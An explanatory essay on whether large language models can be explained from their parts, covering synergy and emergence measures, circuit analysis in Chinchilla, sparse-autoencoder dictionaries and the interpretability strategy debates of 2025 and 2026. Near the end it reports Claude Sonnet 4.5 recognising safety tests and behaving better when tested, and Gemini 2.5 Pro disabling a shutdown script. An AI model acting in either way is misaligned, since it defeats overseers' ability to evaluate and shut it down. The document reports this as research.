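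Ren and colleagues list several cases where the result fails. One is a network that detects sky by checking whether any of ten patches is blue. The formula turns this simple OR into 1,023 effects, each +1 or −1. Another is parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd. They argue that an OR can count as one concept and that parity isn't typical of real classification tasks.

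*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) therefore uses OR terms as well as AND terms, and the sum still matches the output for every choice of hidden inputs. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) optimised the choice between the two kinds of term and got fewer large effects than with the original formula. So how sparse a network looks depends partly on which terms the researcher allows. The same group acknowledges in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) that no theory guarantees that a combination with a large effect is a meaningful concept.

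For one sentence, a few dozen numbers roughly reproduce 1,024 outputs, which is a real compression. But finding them takes 1,024 runs of the model, and a 30-word sentence would take about a billion. The method also uses only the network's outputs, so two networks with the same outputs have the same effects even if they compute those outputs differently. Ren and colleagues themselves attribute sparsity to the task, not to the architecture or the internal features.

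### What a high score would establish

AND gates alone can score positively on all of these measures. A single gate has at least 0.19 bits of synergy, its two inputs have a combined effect of 1, and Hoel's network of six gates shows causal emergence. A neuron with the right bias is an AND gate, and anyone who knows its weights and bias can predict its output for every input. A high score can therefore show that parts interact, which is useful to know before studying them one at a time, but it doesn't show that there is a new level of organisation or that part-by-part explanation fails.

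Riedl and Rosas treat synergy as necessary for emergence, and one of the tests they describe comes closer to coarse-graining. It asks whether a large-scale variable $V$ predicts its own future better than the parts do separately:

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

Suppose two bits change at random at every step, except that their XOR stays the same. The XOR predicts its own next value perfectly and neither bit alone predicts it at all, so $\Psi$ is 1. Unlike a single XOR gate, this system has a large-scale variable with a rule of its own.

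But $\Psi$ can also be negative for a good coarse variable. If three neurons all hold the same bit and keep it, the bit predicts itself, but $\Psi$ is 1 − 3 = −2. Language models may well have variables like this, since Claude 3.5 Haiku represented Texas with a group of features.

A positive $\Psi$ doesn't guarantee better performance either. In an experiment by Riedl, groups of ten language-model agents proposed whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. $\Psi$ was positive for the group's error, but neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted which groups succeeded. Groups improved only when they had both.

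Krakauer and colleagues require coarse variables to screen off the details, meaning that the details add nothing to a prediction made from the coarse variables. Hoel's four-state system passes this test because learning whether the system is in A, B or C doesn't help predict what comes next if we already know it is in the group. The two columns of the table therefore agree in every row. The coarse description has half as many states and loses nothing, whatever inputs the experimenter chooses.

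For language models, the synergy scores locate a region but don't identify any variable that screens off the rest. The core and the J-space overlap in depth, but the scores don't show whether they are the same structure. The scores also can't show whether larger models have more synergy, because Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 before comparing models of different sizes.

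## Whether a large model can be explained from its parts

A synergy score can show that parts interact, but not whether knowing the parts is enough to predict the whole. Researchers mostly debate this question when they argue about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into features and circuits. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the attempt is based on a mistake and that its funders should scale it down.

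### An objection with three parts

Their case combines a claim about emergence, a claim about compression and a claim about the field's record, and each needs different evidence.

On the emergence view, AI models are complex systems, with countless weak, nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components. Such systems have properties that a few of the same components would lack. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore want researchers to start from high-level representations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons. This is close to Anderson's argument that people who know the basic laws still can't reconstruct everything from them. But the weather is an imperfect comparison, because nobody can measure every molecule in the atmosphere. Anyone with a model's weights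 can record every activation and change any of them, so the difficulty is in interpreting the activations.

Hendrycks and Hiscott base their compression claim on the size of an advanced model's weights, which take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. Reducing a terabyte to a kilobyte is a billionfold compression, and they argue that if this were possible, the model itself could probably be much smaller. A short explanation would also leave out the edge cases where no simple rule works, and systems often become dangerous in those cases.

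This is a good argument against summarising a whole model in a paragraph, but most researchers try to explain one behaviour at a time. One sentence can explain how to look up a number in a phone book, even though the phone book can't be shortened much either. If most of a model's weights store facts, the way it retrieves them could still have a short description. Olah similarly compares a model to a large database, which people can understand because its many entries are organised.

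A comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post that defends full reverse engineering, contains a harder form of the objection. It argues roughly that to be certain about even one behaviour, a researcher has to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change the answer. Suppose someone has found the circuit that makes a model refuse to help with weapons. A rare phrase might switch that circuit off through features that nobody has looked at. Ruling this out requires knowledge of the whole model, however short the description of the circuit is.

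Hendrycks and Hiscott discuss five methods. One of them, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when some of the network's layers were set to random values. In another case, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded most to other kinds. These are real failures, but saliency maps don't trace a network's computation, so their failure is weaker evidence against methods that do.

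*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field with examples of practical benefits. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers, and the discovery of register tokens improved image models. These examples are evidence against the claim that the field has produced nothing useful, but they don't show that anyone can predict a large model's behavior from its parts.

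### Small circuits as a check

Olah agrees that people will mostly work at a higher level. In his 2023 essay, he compares circuits to the axioms of mathematics and the assembly instructions of a computer. Mathematicians rarely argue from axioms and programmers rarely write in assembly, but with effort both can go back to them to check a claim. If a circuit is small enough, researchers can settle a statement about it by mathematical reasoning. But the statement covers far less than the model's overall behaviour, so researchers would have to build abstractions on top.

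Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with Olah about whether a high-level description of a model needs to be checked against its parts. They think a high-level analysis is often enough to predict a complex system, and that looking at the details can mislead. Olah thinks researchers who start from a plausible hypothesis will find support for it even when it's wrong, as when a probe detects dog heads in a layer that has no dog-head feature.

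He also suggests that a theory of small parts could prove useful by predicting where a large-scale theory fails. The ideal gas law works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and explaining why requires a theory of molecules. His example from neural networks is a bump in an early graph of loss against training compute, at the point where the best networks went from one layer to two. He thinks induction heads, which ordinarily need two layers, probably caused the bump.

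If Olah is right, researchers who know a circuit should be able to say where a simpler description of the model will fail. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, explanations based on circuits should keep failing on inputs that nobody studied, and descriptions based on high-level representations should fail less often.

### A multiple-choice circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, provide evidence on this from Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an ability that appeared only in the largest of three sizes. They scored each model on whether it gave the right letter and, separately, on whether it preferred the text of the right answer:

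| Parameters | Right letter | Right text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing gives 25%. The middle model evidently had some of the knowledge but couldn't connect it to a letter. The two smaller models did no better than chance even on questions that required no knowledge, only matching a given word to one of the options. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard for a network.

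Chinchilla has 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers in total. On multiple-choice questions, 45 of them accounted for 80% of the direct contributions in favour of the correct letter. When researchers copied the outputs of these 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

A part-by-part explanation is possible, at least in outline, for how a large model answers multiple-choice questions, an ability that smaller models lack. Some attention heads carry information from the text of the correct option to the last token. "Correct letter" heads use this information to attend to the label of that option, and then copy the letter. But Lieberum and colleagues left out how the model determines which option is correct, and they studied only the last stage of the circuit closely. They also couldn't explain why the two components with the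 largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

They then investigated what the correct letter heads respond to. They could reduce the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions. Subtracting the average from the vectors for four equally common labels leaves four vectors that add up to zero, so they fit in three dimensions. In the reduced space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron.

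The geometry alone can't settle whether a corner means "B" or "second item", because on ordinary questions the second item is always B. To separate the two, Lieberum and colleagues changed the format and tested whether the three dimensions still worked:

| Change to the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
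| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | Only a third to a half of the loss recovered |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 as labels | Chinchilla itself did poorly |

The heads therefore seem to use a mixture of position in the list and the particular letter. With random letters, the vectors pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter, which can reduce attention to the right label. For example, suppose the right label's attention score is 4 higher than those of the other three, so it gets $e^4/(e^4+3)$, or 95%, of the attention among the four labels. If the relevant parts of the query and the key both shrink to half their length, the gap falls to 1 and the share to 48%.

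Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this study as a case where a slight change of format made the identified components perform worse. That is true of the change to random letters, but not of the changes to the punctuation and the introduction. The failure with numbers doesn't count against the explanation in the same way, because the model failed too. Lieberum and colleagues informally noticed that the heads paid almost no attention to the numbers, although the information to be copied seemed intact. Knowing the circuit helped them locate the failure, as Olah would hope, but only after it had happened.

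Lieberum and colleagues also tried to write the heads as a short program that finds the number of the correct item, attends to the label with that number and copies it. The program wrongly implies that the heads work with any labels. They expect this error to matter for unusual sets of labels such as 1, 2, C and D. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe this kind of lost edge case. The vectors contain the missing detail but are much harder to reason about. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that code may suit a rough account of a whole circuit, while detailed work probably has to use the linear algebra.

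### Parts that depend on the dictionary

Anyone can count Chinchilla's attention heads, but a list of features depends on the autoencoder that produced it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough dictionary of features would contain a model's true parts. They call a set of parts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no part splits into smaller ones).

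Their simplest example has three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, and use two at a time. A larger one might have nine entries, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use one at a time. Training favours the larger dictionary because its sparsity penalty is lower. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one. Using both at strength 1 gives a total of 2 under the usual penalty. A single "blue square" direction of length one can produce the same vector at strength $\sqrt{2}$, which gives about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the vector perfectly, so the larger one looks better even though it hides the composition.

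A broad feature in a small dictionary can also divide into narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues mention a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Absorption is a related problem that can make a feature's label wrong. Suppose a dictionary has entries for "bird" and "robin". Both should be active on a sentence about a robin, but training can again reduce the penalty by building the bird direction into the "robin" entry and leaving "bird" at zero. The "bird" entry then responds to every bird except robins, and an attribution graph for a sentence about a robin would show no "bird" feature. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) lists absorption and splitting among the ways a dictionary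 can stop matching a model's real features, but adds that researchers are already proposing solutions.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved entries between dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller one with 768. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstruction, so it had been missing information altogether. Other entries in the larger dictionary resembled several in the smaller one, as an entry for "blue square" would resemble separate entries for "blue" and "square".

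To test whether the entries in an autoencoder's 49,152-entry dictionary could be broken down further, researchers trained a second autoencoder, with only 2,304 entries, on their directions. The second autoencoder split the "Einstein" direction into pieces for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of an entry's pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time.

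These pieces accounted for about 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" could also have a component of its own. Overlapping directions don't prove that GPT-2 computes "Einstein" from "science" and "Germany". Leask and colleagues studied only two models, didn't study very large dictionaries, and are unsure whether canonical parts exist. They recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

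This doesn't rule out part-by-part explanation, because two different lists of parts can both predict the same behaviour. But it makes claims about composition less certain. A later feature for blue squares looks like an AND of two sub-features under the six-entry dictionary, but like a copy of a single entry under the nine-entry one. To test which description fits the model, researchers would have to change only the colour inside it and see whether later layers respond as they would to a real change of colour.

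### The features that are missing

Larger dictionaries find new features, but there may be far too many to find. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah considered an autoencoder that had found 13 million features in Claude, including features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude also had information about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about where streets cross. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks, which would mean at least a hundred times as many features. If San Francisco is typical, Claude would have over a billion features in total.

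Rare features are hard to find because an autoencoder learns from examples. If a particular coffee shop comes up once in a billion tokens, even ten billion tokens of training data contain only about ten examples of it. Olah thinks that most features may be this rare, and that without a breakthrough it may be impossible to find features below a certain frequency.

The estimate assumes that a model has a separate feature for everything it represents. It might instead combine features it already has, just as six features can describe nine coloured shapes. A city with 1,000 streets has almost 500,000 possible pairs of streets, and a model could represent a crossing by combining two street features. The number of missing features could then be much smaller, but researchers would also need to know how the model combines features.

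Missing features matter most for Olah's long-term hope of supporting claims such as "this model will never lie". In 2023 he suggested that a complete set of features might let researchers go through everything a model could do, though he called the idea highly speculative. Very rare features have little effect on average performance, but any one of them could be an exception to a "never" claim. On this point, Olah's later estimate supports the worry about edge cases.

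### How small connections add up

Even a complete list of features would not explain the connections between them, many of which are side effects of superposition. Two random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions typically overlap by $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.01 when $d$ is 10,000. One such connection is harmless on its own, but a large dictionary has an enormous number of them.

Suppose the dictionary has 30 million features, as the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku does, and each feature writes to the residual stream at strength 1. A later feature then has 30 million incoming connections, nearly all accidental. The squares of the accidental weights add up to about 3,000, while a real connection with a weight of 1 adds only 1, so the full table of weights is mostly noise.

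Far less of this noise is present on any one input. If 235 features are active at a token, as in Haiku's transcoder, their accidental contributions to a later feature partly cancel, and the typical total is

$$\sqrt{\frac{235}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.15$$

A threshold of 0.6 would block this nearly every time. But with 30 million later features, well over a thousand would still have totals large enough to pass the threshold by accident, which is several times the number that should be active. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes almost all of these errors, but also removes any real signal weaker than 0.9. Errors that get through become inputs to the next layer.

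Real directions aren't random, because training adjusts them to reduce interference that harms predictions. The calculation therefore shows the interference that training has to work against, not how much remains in Claude. It also shows why researchers can't safely ignore every small connection. Ten thousand independent effects of size 0.001 typically add up to about 0.1, but if they all have the same sign, they add up to 10. The "countless weak connections" in the emergence claim are a problem for part-by-part explanation mainly when their effects add up in the same direction.

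Testing the connections one at a time doesn't fully solve this, because when a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts can compensate. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that this happened in Chinchilla, which would make a component look less important than it normally is. The commenter who doubted full reverse engineering also gives this self-repair as a reason they became less optimistic.

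### Changes of strategy in 2025 and 2026

Research groups began to change their plans before Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote. Their article opens with Google DeepMind's announcement in March 2025 that it would give mechanistic interpretability less priority, though the team later described the decision as being about sparse autoencoders. The next month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work in the field in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, he hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

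By September 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had become much less hopeful about full understanding. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Around the start of December, the team explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Nanda (2025) presented it in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team would work on specific safety problems rather than try to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would measure progress on concrete test tasks and try the simplest methods first.

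The team said it had learned little from measuring how accurately its autoencoders reconstructed activations. It had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It still considered autoencoders good for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for. It recommended that researchers who already know what they want to study build a dataset for that purpose.

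Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in some safety tests, but it had become better at recognising that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features did no better than this simpler method. The result, which did not require a full circuit, supports working with high-level representations, as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

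Some of a model's behaviour can be explained without looking inside the model. DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This test was important because written reasoning isn't always reliable. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, gives this unreliability as a reason to check such explanations against the model's internal mechanisms.

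The DeepMind team wanted part of the field to continue with basic science, and did not claim that full reverse engineering was impossible. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argued for continuing with full reverse engineering too. Its main evidence was that circuits are becoming simpler. The 2022 circuit for the "John and Mary" task used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's researchers can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

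They get these circuits by training new models designed to be easier to interpret, so the result doesn't yet explain existing models. Their next goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. They also report in the post that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding that researchers can devise, and they accept that full understanding "might not even be possible".

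Another critique, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to judging interpretability by whether it beats simpler methods on a task, because research can pass this test without improving anyone's understanding. The J-space work from 2026 shows that studying high-level representations can be combined with studying a model's parts. Gurnee and colleagues started from high-level representations, as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, and then used the weights and individual attention heads to check their findings.
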